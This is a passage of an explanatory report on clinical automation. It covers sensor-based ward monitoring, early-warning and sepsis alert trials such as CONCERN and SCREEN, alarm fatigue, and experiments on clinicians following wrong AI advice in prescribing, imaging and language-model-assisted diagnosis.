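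An error missed in a signed note could undermine later checks. A careful clinician who doubts a statement in a summary will look it up in the record, but if the statement came from a colleague's faulty note, the record will appear to confirm it.

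## What changes when machines do the bedside monitoring?

Much of the record on a hospital ward consists of measurements that nurses have traditionally collected by going from bed to bed every few hours. Sensors and software can now do a lot of this work. An anaesthetist stays beside the patient even when charting is automated, but a ward nurse whose patients wear sensors may have no reason to enter a room until an alarm sounds. Automation could therefore change how often ward nurses see their patients as well as how they respond to alarms.

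### The observation round

On an observation round, a nurse measures each patient's blood pressure, pulse, temperature, oxygen level and breathing rate. The nurse also looks at the patient, talks with them briefly, writes down the readings and judges whether something is wrong.

Hospitals turned part of that judgement into fixed rules long before they had AI. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* dates the first "track-and-trigger" system to 1997. This kind of early-warning score gives points for each abnormal reading, and a high total requires the nurse to call for help. In Britain's National Early Warning Score, a breathing rate of 25 or more scores three points, and a total of seven triggers an emergency response.

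Nurses also notice things that the score leaves out. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) gives some examples. A patient may grow paler while needing gradually more oxygen, or seem slightly less clear-headed. Blood pressure may take longer to recover after the nurse turns the patient in bed. A sensor could record the slower recovery, but not that anyone had turned the patient. A patient may also mention a new pain in conversation that nobody had thought to ask about.

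But periodic rounds are a poor way to catch sudden changes. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that monitored surgical patients continuously and hid the readings from staff. Nurses measuring every four hours missed more than 90% of the episodes in which a patient's oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for a full hour, and about half of the prolonged episodes of low blood pressure. Staff also often leave early-warning scores incomplete or unrecorded, according to *Reliability of an all-in-one wearable sensor for continuous vital signs monitoring*.

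Hospitals can automate some parts of the round and leave others to the nurse:

| Part of the round | What can replace it |
|---|---|
| Measuring | Wearable sensors, cuffs on a timer |
| Writing | Automatic upload to the chart |
| Judging | Computed early-warning scores, sepsis alerts, predictive models |
| Looking | Cameras, still under test |
| Talking | Nothing in ordinary use |

*Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* describes a London trial in which patients wear a wrist probe for oxygen and pulse and a chest sensor for breathing rate. A Dutch project is testing a camera that monitors patients after heart surgery. Some American hospitals have added remote nurses, who review the records of patients that software has picked out as high-risk. They pass their findings to the hospital's rapid response team, which treats deteriorating patients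 on the wards. The remote nurses can screen out some false alarms, but they have to rely on the records alone.

### One alert in seven

Most patients on a ward are not about to deteriorate, so even a fairly accurate system gives mostly false alarms. Suppose that 2% of patients will deteriorate. The system gives an alert for 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent for 90% of the others (its specificity). For 1,000 patients, the results are:

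| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will deteriorate | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Will not deteriorate | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All patients | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, is

16 ÷ (16 + 98) ≈ 14%,

or about one in seven. Better sensitivity hardly helps. If the system caught all 20 patients, the share would rise only to 17%. Raising specificity from 90% to 98% would bring it to 45%, because nearly all the false alerts come from the large group of stable patients.

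When most alarms are false, staff begin to answer them late or ignore them. This alarm fatigue is the opposite of complacency, because staff rely on the machine too little. The same system can cause both. Nurses learn to discount its alerts because 86% of them are false. They also learn not to worry about patients who trigger no alert, because 99.5% of those patients do not deteriorate, although the group includes four of the 20 who will.

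Ignoring the alerts would still be a mistake if nurses had time to check them. An alert raises the probability that a patient is deteriorating from 2% to 14%, so if each check takes ten minutes, nurses find one deteriorating patient for about every 70 minutes of checking. That seems a good use of time, unless they already knew which patients were getting worse or the checks take time from someone sicker.

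The calculation also assumes that each patient is scored only once. Many models rescore patients at least once an hour, so a stable patient has many chances to set off a false alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many validations evaluate a model per patient, for example by using each patient's highest score, which can't show how often the alarm goes off for the same patient.

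### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

The best-known disappointing alert is for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hundreds of American hospitals turned on a prediction model included in their Epic record system. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, a test on patients whose data its developers had not used.

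*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that a sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, which means about seven false alerts for each true one.

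Results at other hospitals ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies, covering 922,754 patients or admissions, and found a combined result of 0.65. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic has since developed a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems and found areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. That is much better than the first version, but the share of true alerts was still low, which can happen when a condition is uncommon even if the model ranks patients well. The number of alerts was also high, and performance varied considerably between institutions.

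### From the alert to the bedside

Even an accurate alert helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarises a trial of 19,116 patients at one American hospital, in which software sent alerts to the nurse manager in real time. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but these patients did no better than those whose alerts nobody received.

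In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) studied a system at a British hospital that sent abnormal vital signs to the rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

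Few studies report how quickly staff respond to alerts. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a study from Korea in which clinicians were free to ignore the alert, reports that within 24 hours they had reassessed or treated 48.4% of the 2,906 patients with an alert. Of the patients they reassessed or treated, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the other patients with an alert.

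Clinicians chose whom to reassess, and they may have passed over patients for whom they could do little, which would make responding look more effective than it was. Only about 1.6% of all patients with an alert went on to have an arrest, so a doctor who ignored an alert would rarely see any consequence. This helps explain why so many alerts got no response.

*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* avoids that problem by comparing periods before and after three Korean hospitals introduced an alert based on four routine vital signs. In this retrospective analysis of 164,761 admissions, ward arrests were 21% lower and deaths 15% lower with the alert. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a randomised trial of such an alert.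 Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a company that sells one.

HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* describes the strongest recent evidence on sepsis alerts, the SCREEN trial of 60,055 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. All the wards began without screening, and every two months another five, chosen at random, switched it on. Within 12 hours of an alert, doctors who could see it were 30% more likely to test the patient's blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with screening.

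This alert clearly changed what doctors did. But *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality*, a physician's article in Sensible Medicine, criticized the trial's report for never discussing whether the absolute reduction in deaths was large enough to matter. The extra attention also had side effects. Patients on screened wards had more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more new kidney replacement therapy and more *C. difficile* infections (bacterial gut infections that often follow antibiotic use), though they needed less medication to support blood pressure.

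### Sensors that never leave the patient

Continuous monitoring can detect problems much earlier than rounds do. In the Danish study *Time to detection of serious adverse events* (2025), the first severe deviation in vital signs came a median of 42.8 hours before a serious complication, compared with 13 minutes for the other method of detection. This lead time is useful only if staff can tell the deviations that precede a complication from the many that resolve without one.

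Khanna and colleagues tested whether earlier detection helps patients. For a year, two surgical wards at a North Carolina hospital switched between two ways of monitoring roughly every four weeks. All patients wore a wrist monitor. Under one method, nurses could see the readings and received alerts on their phones. Under the other, the researchers covered the monitors and switched off all but the most extreme alarms.

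The analysis included 798 patients at higher risk of heart trouble. Patients with visible monitoring spent a median of 71 minutes with low oxygen over 48 hours, compared with 104 minutes for the others. Time with low blood pressure or a fast heart rate did not differ significantly. They also had fewer transfers to intensive care (21 against 31) and fewer deaths (4 against 7), but these differences could easily be due to chance.

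The researchers had also planned to grade what nurses did after each alarm, from nothing to calling the rapid response team, but dropped this because nurses had not documented their responses well enough. About 55% of patients in each arm received new oxygen therapy, so that doesn't explain the difference in oxygen levels. Khanna and colleagues think nurses probably did small things more often, such as repositioning a patient or encouraging deep breaths. If they are right, some of the most useful responses were not recorded. The missing documentation also means the trial can't show whether nurses suffered from alarm fatigue, although the researchers suspect they did.

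Hospitals can reduce false alarms by choosing more extreme limits, but patients then have to get sicker before an alarm sounds. *Corrigendum to continuous vital sign monitoring* gives revised results from a smaller trial in which researchers first worked out suitable thresholds, such as an oxygen saturation of 85% where the North Carolina wards used 90%. With these limits, 60 of 73 alarms (82%) counted as useful, and nurses intervened 49 times, compared with 30 times when they couldn't see the monitor. Patients spent 28% less time with abnormal readings, but the confidence interval ran from 53% less to 10% more.

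None of this shows what happens when sensors replace nurses' visits. In North Carolina, nurses in both arms still took vital signs every four hours. The London trial also keeps its manual rounds, and so did *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications*, a Dutch trial that the pandemic cut short. These trials compare rounds plus a sensor with rounds alone. A hospital that replaced rounds with sensors would lose whatever nurses learn by visiting, and these trials do not measure the effect of that loss.

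*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials and found no type of monitoring that clearly reduced deaths or transfers to intensive care. Compared with standard care, the odds ratio for death was 0.91 with rule-based alerts (95% credible interval 0.35 to 2.30), 1.22 with predictive models (0.61 to 2.31) and 0.70 with continuous monitoring (0.36 to 1.29). The intervals are so wide that each type could prevent many deaths or cause some. The main analysis left out the SCREEN trial, which followed patients for longer. Including it changed the estimate for rule-based alerts to 0.86 (0.53 to 1.41), still inconclusive.

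Staff can also adapt to a monitor in ways its designers didn't intend. In one trial in the review, some beds had a screen showing the patient's predicted risk, and clinicians tended to move patients they thought were sicker into those beds. They evidently valued the display, but moving patients spoiled the comparison with beds that had no screen.

### The CONCERN trial

Yin and colleagues also excluded the most striking recent result from their main analysis, because the trial included both ordinary wards and intensive care units. In that trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Rossetti and colleagues tested an early-warning system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses). CONCERN checks the chart for signs that a nurse is worried, while other systems mostly check for abnormal readings.

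Nurses who are worried about a patient take more readings than hospital policy requires, take them at different times and add comments beside the numbers, according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which sets out the theory behind the AI model, notes that colleagues rarely look at those comments. Nurses could circle a worrying value in red on a paper chart, but the EHR has no equally visible way to flag one.

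The developers trained the model on 217,166 hospital stays between 2015 and 2019 to identify which charting patterns came before a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or death. It uses the previous 24 hours to predict the next 24. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. They can open the icon to see the reasons for the score. The icon doesn't interrupt them, so it avoids one of the main causes of alarm fatigue, but they can also overlook it.

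The researchers randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States to show the icon or continue with usual care. Each site took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. The analysis covered 60,893 stays and excluded patients with a do-not-resuscitate order.

| First event during the stay | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
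|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

The risk of death was about a third lower where staff could see the icon. These staff may have noticed deterioration sooner and sent more patients to intensive care while treatment could still help, which would fit the rise in transfers. Rates of cardiac arrest and readmission did not differ significantly. Rossetti and colleagues first reported that stays were 11.2% shorter, but Yin and colleagues, citing a 2026 correction, give a ratio of 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99), a reduction of about 4%.

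NEJM Journal Watch calculates from the raw death rates that the system would need to cover 250 patients to prevent one death. This is probably a little optimistic, because the usual-care group happened to include 12 intensive care units and the intervention group nine, and death rates are higher in intensive care. Applying the hazard ratio, which accounts for this difference, to the usual-care death rate gives about one death prevented per 300 patients. That would still be a very good result for an intervention as simple as an icon.

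The way the trial counted deaths raises another doubt about the benefit. The table includes a death only if it was the patient's first recorded event, so someone who went to intensive care and died there a week later counts as a transfer. More transfers would therefore lower the death count even if the same number of people died. After adjustment, the extra transfers and the deaths avoided each amount to about 0.34% of patients. The counting method could explain the whole benefit only if almost all the extra patients transferred later died, which is unlikely, but it could explain part of it. Counting all deaths in hospital would resolve this doubt.

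The trial also didn't report how quickly anyone came to the bedside after an icon changed colour. A one-third fall in mortality is large for a display that people can ignore, especially as predictive models in other trials have shown no clear benefit. The trial needs to be repeated elsewhere, and Rossetti and colleagues themselves caution that nurses in other countries may chart differently.

### What automated charting could do to the signal

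If the result holds, a nurse's decision to take a reading contains information beyond the reading. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system would not work without what nurses enter. Automated charting might remove some of that information. The trial varied whether staff saw the icon, not how readings reached the chart, so what follows is inference.

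The simplest risk is that automatic readings make the extra ones a worried nurse takes harder to detect. Suppose hospital policy requires six sets of readings a day and the nurse takes ten. That 67% increase is easy to detect. If a sensor records a set every 15 minutes, the chart already has 96 a day, and the nurse's four extra sets raise the total by only 4%. Engineers could solve this by labelling each reading as manual or automatic and having the model count only the manual ones.

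Labels wouldn't help if nurses stopped taking extra readings. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient and sees a fresh blood pressure on the screen has less reason to measure it again, so her worry wouldn't show in the flowsheet. Comments and decisions about medicines might still reveal it, but if software also drafted a comment for every patient, it would be harder to see which patients a nurse had chosen to write about.

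The icon could also affect the charting that the model relies on. A nurse who sees green may feel reassured and chart less, and the model would treat the sparser charting as a sign that the nurse was not concerned and keep the icon green. If this loop operated during the trial, it was evidently too weak to cancel the benefit over a year, since mortality was still lower. It might be stronger where sensors already take the routine readings.

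Automation could still be worth the loss. Continuous readings would catch many of the low-oxygen episodes that rounds miss, and a model trained on them might predict deterioration as well as CONCERN does. Hospitals could also ask nurses whether they are worried, although a box that nurses must tick every shift may soon become as routine as the readings. Automating charting while leaving CONCERN running unchanged would be risky, because the model learned from charts that nurses filled in largely by hand. If their extra readings disappeared, it could keep showing green icons without any sign of a fault.

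## Do clinicians follow machine advice when it is wrong?

Staff use a deterioration score to decide which patient to look at. A drafted note or summary, by contrast, can contain a diagnosis or a plan, so a doctor who reviews one may be judging advice as well as checking facts. One UC Davis draft, for example, contained an unplanned instruction to start aspirin, which would have looked like a treatment decision to the next reader.

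Software can also advise physicians before there is a note to review. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based assistant that suggested diagnoses while physicians were still gathering information, and found signs that they relied on it too much.

Researchers have mostly studied wrong advice in diagnosis and prescribing, where the clinician still has a decision to make. A doctor who signs an AI scribe's draft has usually reached a diagnosis and said it aloud, so the draft mostly repeats the doctor's own opinion. These studies are more relevant when the software adds a conclusion the doctor never stated, or when the reader wasn't at the visit, as with a summary of a long hospital record.

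### Counting changed minds

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided without the machine. The most direct method is to have the clinician answer a case alone, then see the machine's advice and answer again. Changing a correct answer to match wrong advice is called a negative consultation, and changing a wrong answer to match correct advice is called a positive consultation.

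Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, used this method with 26 British general practitioners, who each prescribed for 20 simulated cases. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases. Negative consultations made up 5.2% of all 520 cases. A review by Goddard and others from the same year, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found rates of 6% to 11% in several medical specialties.

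These rates sound low partly because they include cases in which a negative consultation was impossible. The advice was wrong in about 156 of Goddard's 520 cases (30%). The doctors' first answers were right about half the time (50.4%), and Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random, so doctors who had answered correctly received wrong advice in roughly 79 cases. They made 27 negative consultations (5.2% of 520), so they gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when the machine contradicted it.

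Other experiments don't ask clinicians for a first answer. Some compare clinicians who get wrong advice with clinicians who get none, which measures the harm the advice does. Others compare wrong advice with correct advice, which produces larger differences because they include the lost benefit of correct advice as well as the harm from wrong advice.

### Prescribing

The doctors in Goddard's study prescribed more accurately with the tool's advice, even though it was wrong nearly a third of the time. The advice led them to change 13.1% of their prescriptions from wrong to right and 5.2% from right to wrong, so their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%.

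*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study prescribed from a list of medicines in each of nine scenarios. Each list included one medicine that was clearly dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software gave a correct alert about it. In others it missed the dangerous medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one. The rest had no alerts, and the students knew the software was not checking.

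| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students made errors of omission when the system failed to flag the dangerous medicine and errors of commission when it gave a false alert. They had been warned that alerts were occasionally wrong. They had also been told to check each one against the system's built-in drug reference and to trust the reference if the two disagreed, but most still followed the false alert.

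The same figures show how unreliable the alerts would have to be before students were better off without them. Counting both kinds of error, students made about 56 errors per 100 scenarios without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with incorrect ones. If *q* is the share of scenarios with incorrect alerts, the alerts reduce errors as long as

14 × (1 − *q*) + 142 × *q* < 56,

which means that *q* must be below about a third. This treats leaving out a safe medicine as just as harmful as prescribing a dangerous one, which is often untrue. It also assumes that students would trust the alerts equally at every level of reliability. Qualified doctors, who know more about medicines, would presumably catch more of the errors themselves.

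### Reading images

The most quoted experiment on wrong advice in diagnosis comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

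| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists were following the suggestions, but the table overstates the harm. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not test how well the same radiologists read mammograms without AI. If they would have rated 65% correctly on their own, for example, part of each gap is improvement from correct suggestions, not harm from wrong ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that the readings did not affect any patients.

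An AI system can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The comparison with unaided reading makes this better evidence of harm, but the study was small and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. A summary that leaves out a diagnosis might have a similar effect on a doctor who has not read the full record.

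*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read written cases of acute respiratory failure, with test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while a model built to be systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5).

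The 11-point fall that Jabbour and colleagues found is much smaller than the gaps in the mammography experiment, partly because they compared biased advice with no advice. Their clinicians also had the patient's history, examination and blood tests, which could contradict the AI, whereas the radiologists had to judge from the images. A doctor who reads a drafted assessment after seeing the patient has at least as much independent evidence as Jabbour's clinicians, so the 11-point fall is probably the better guide to how a wrong draft would affect that doctor.

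### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent sentences, which might make their errors more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether such errors would still mislead 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six written cases and had the option to consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

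The physicians who received the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who received error-free ones. As in the mammography experiment, part of this difference comes from the loss of good advice. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, only that these physicians were still susceptible to faulty suggestions after taking it.

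Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the more informative method of asking physicians for their own answer before showing them the machine's. The 46 participants, all physicians who treat skin disease, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering a question alone, the physician saw an answer from CORA, a system in which a language model bases its answer on passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physician judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

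Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. Only one physician did worse with CORA than without it. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician gave up the correct answer. Goddard's experiment found a similar rate, about a third, although the tasks and technology were quite different. In the other six cases where physicians abandoned a correct answer, CORA had apparently agreed with that answer, so not every change to a wrong answer is automation bias.

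The study had no group that reconsidered each question without CORA, and some physicians might have corrected their answers after a second look alone. Asking for a first answer may also have made physicians more resistant to wrong advice than they would be at work, where they don't have to answer before seeing the software's advice.

### Experience and pressure of time

Experience seems to protect clinicians somewhat from following wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found a far larger difference between two levels of training in breast imaging, with an odds ratio of 0.09 in favour of the more advanced. But it studied only 20 residents,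 who read written descriptions instead of images. Goddard's less experienced doctors changed their prescriptions more often after seeing the advice, but did not make significantly more negative consultations. The experiment had only 27 negative consultations in total, so it could easily have missed a difference.

Rosbach and colleagues examined experience, confidence and time pressure together. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then do so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate available. Genetic tests are reliable only when a sample contains enough tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true percentage. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 were incorrect after the participant had been correct without it, and 29 changed from incorrect to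 correct.

On that measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But it brought participants' estimates closer to the truth on average, even though it pushed some across the threshold. Some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, because people who estimate a percentage by eye don't give exactly the same answer twice. The researchers did not have a group repeat the task unaided, so the number is unknown.

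For half the images, the participants had a ten-second countdown. The AI misled them 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, so time pressure had no visible effect on how often this happened. But when the AI misled them, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. In a statistical model of their final answers, the weight they gave the AI's estimate also rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight they gave their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

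Lyell and colleagues likewise found that neither interruptions nor longer cases affected how often students followed wrong alerts. The interruption was a dose calculation that students had to finish before continuing. Goddard also planned to test time pressure, but dropped the test because too few doctors took part. These results are weak evidence that hurry doesn't matter. A countdown on one image is unlike an evening backlog of 20 unsigned notes, which a tired doctor can clear faster by not checking them at all.

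Pathology experts who were confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were confident in their estimates after seeing the AI's relied on it more. The experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale with the AI's help. Clinicians who feel sure of a diagnosis after reading a machine's suggestion may therefore feel sure because the suggestion matched their own view, or because they accepted it.

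### Explanations and citations

If clinicians could see why a machine gave its answer, they might spot a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing half of their clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used. When the model was biased, accuracy was 11.3 points below the unaided level without these explanations and still 9.1 points below with them. Explanations might help a little, but the 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better).

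The clinicians had a fair chance of noticing the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Perhaps the clinicians did not look closely, or assumed the model had found something they couldn't see.

Explanations may also add little when the model is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw an image showing what had influenced the prediction, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

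A written explanation can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a study in which explanations from a language model made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment with non-experts in which citations increased trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random.

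The dermatology study suggests that physicians can be misled in this way too. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) where they judged that none of its citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) where they judged that at least one did. No passage could have established a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think physicians mistook passages about the right disease or drug for proof of the answer.

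But the causation could run partly in the other direction, because physicians who already doubt their own answer may be more willing to see support for another one. The researchers did not vary the citations and had only 48 decisions to analyze. To settle the question, they propose pairing right and wrong answers with citations that support them, citations that only match the topic, or no citations.

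The citations were still useful overall. Physicians whose first answer was wrong switched to CORA's correct answer in 77% of cases when they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% when they did not. A tool without citations might have misled fewer physicians but also corrected fewer.

### Experts who resist

Some studies find little automation bias among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed experiments in which people analysed data with AI recommendations. Results differed on whether subject specialists over-relied on the AI, even when the systems were automated to a similar degree. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute some of the contradictions to poor task descriptions and a lack of realistic context in the experiments.

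Rosbach and colleagues also concluded that automation bias was not the main influence on their participants. The experts were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, whether the AI was right or wrong. They crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates. Chanda and colleagues similarly pointed out that physicians kept 65% of their correct answers when CORA was wrong, but would have given up nearly all of them if they had simply deferred to it.

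People also over-rely on one another. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing the machine with a colleague would not remove the problem, though a colleague might be wrong more or less often.

The best evidence that the bias need not outweigh the benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in real breast screening, which Sánchez describes. In the trial, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If they had also missed many cancers that the AI overlooked, more women should have been diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without.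 Individual radiologists may still have followed some wrong advice, but the overall screening results were no worse with AI.

### When overriding the machine is the error

Clinicians also make mistakes by rejecting correct advice, and these are easy to overlook because the error looks like the clinician's own. Chanda and colleagues emphasised false reliance, in which physicians gave up a correct answer to follow CORA's wrong advice. This happened 17 times, whereas physicians who were wrong at first failed to adopt CORA's correct advice 61 times.

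The paper's figures also allow a comparison of different ways of using the tool:

| Who decides | Correct answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| An ideal judge who picks the correct answer whenever either had it | 692 | 94.0% |

Physicians would have done better by always accepting CORA's answer than they did by using their own judgement. The last row shows how much better they could have done if they had known when CORA was wrong. The questions came from written examinations and similar collections, where the text contains everything needed to answer. In practice, a patient may tell the doctor something that the system never receives.

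Randomised trials have found the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of them could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The physicians may have asked it poor questions, stuck with their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

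Physicians with AI did better in later trials. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than those without it, but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis whether physicians saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

The systems have also improved. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* described a study published in *Science*. The company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

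With a gap that wide, overriding the system would usually be a mistake. On the hardest cases the system was wrong 17% of the time, so a physician could be right when it was wrong in at most 17 cases out of 100. Even if the physician was right in all 17, a 47-point gap means the system was right and the physician wrong in 64. A physician who overrode the system at every disagreement would therefore replace nearly four correct diagnoses with wrong ones for each error corrected. The ratio would be worse if the physician was right in fewer of the cases that the system got wrong. For emergency cases, the same calculation gives at least 53 correct diagnoses lost for every 20 errors corrected.

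This reasoning applies to a physician who has no specific reason to disagree. A physician who knows that a test result belongs to another patient should reject a diagnosis based on it, however accurate the system is on average. The most important checks are therefore those that use information the machine didn't have.

Doctors are often in that position with a scribe's draft, because they examined the patient and heard the conversation, whereas the software has only the audio. If the draft conflicts with the doctor's memory or the recording of what the patient said, that is a sensible reason to correct it. If the draft suggests a diagnosis the doctor hadn't considered, disagreement alone is a weaker reason to delete it. But Microsoft's result doesn't show that a scribe's suggestions would be as good, because MAI-DxO could ask its own questions and order tests, while an ordinary scribe depends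 on what the doctor chose to ask.

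## Do experienced clinicians lose skills they no longer practise?

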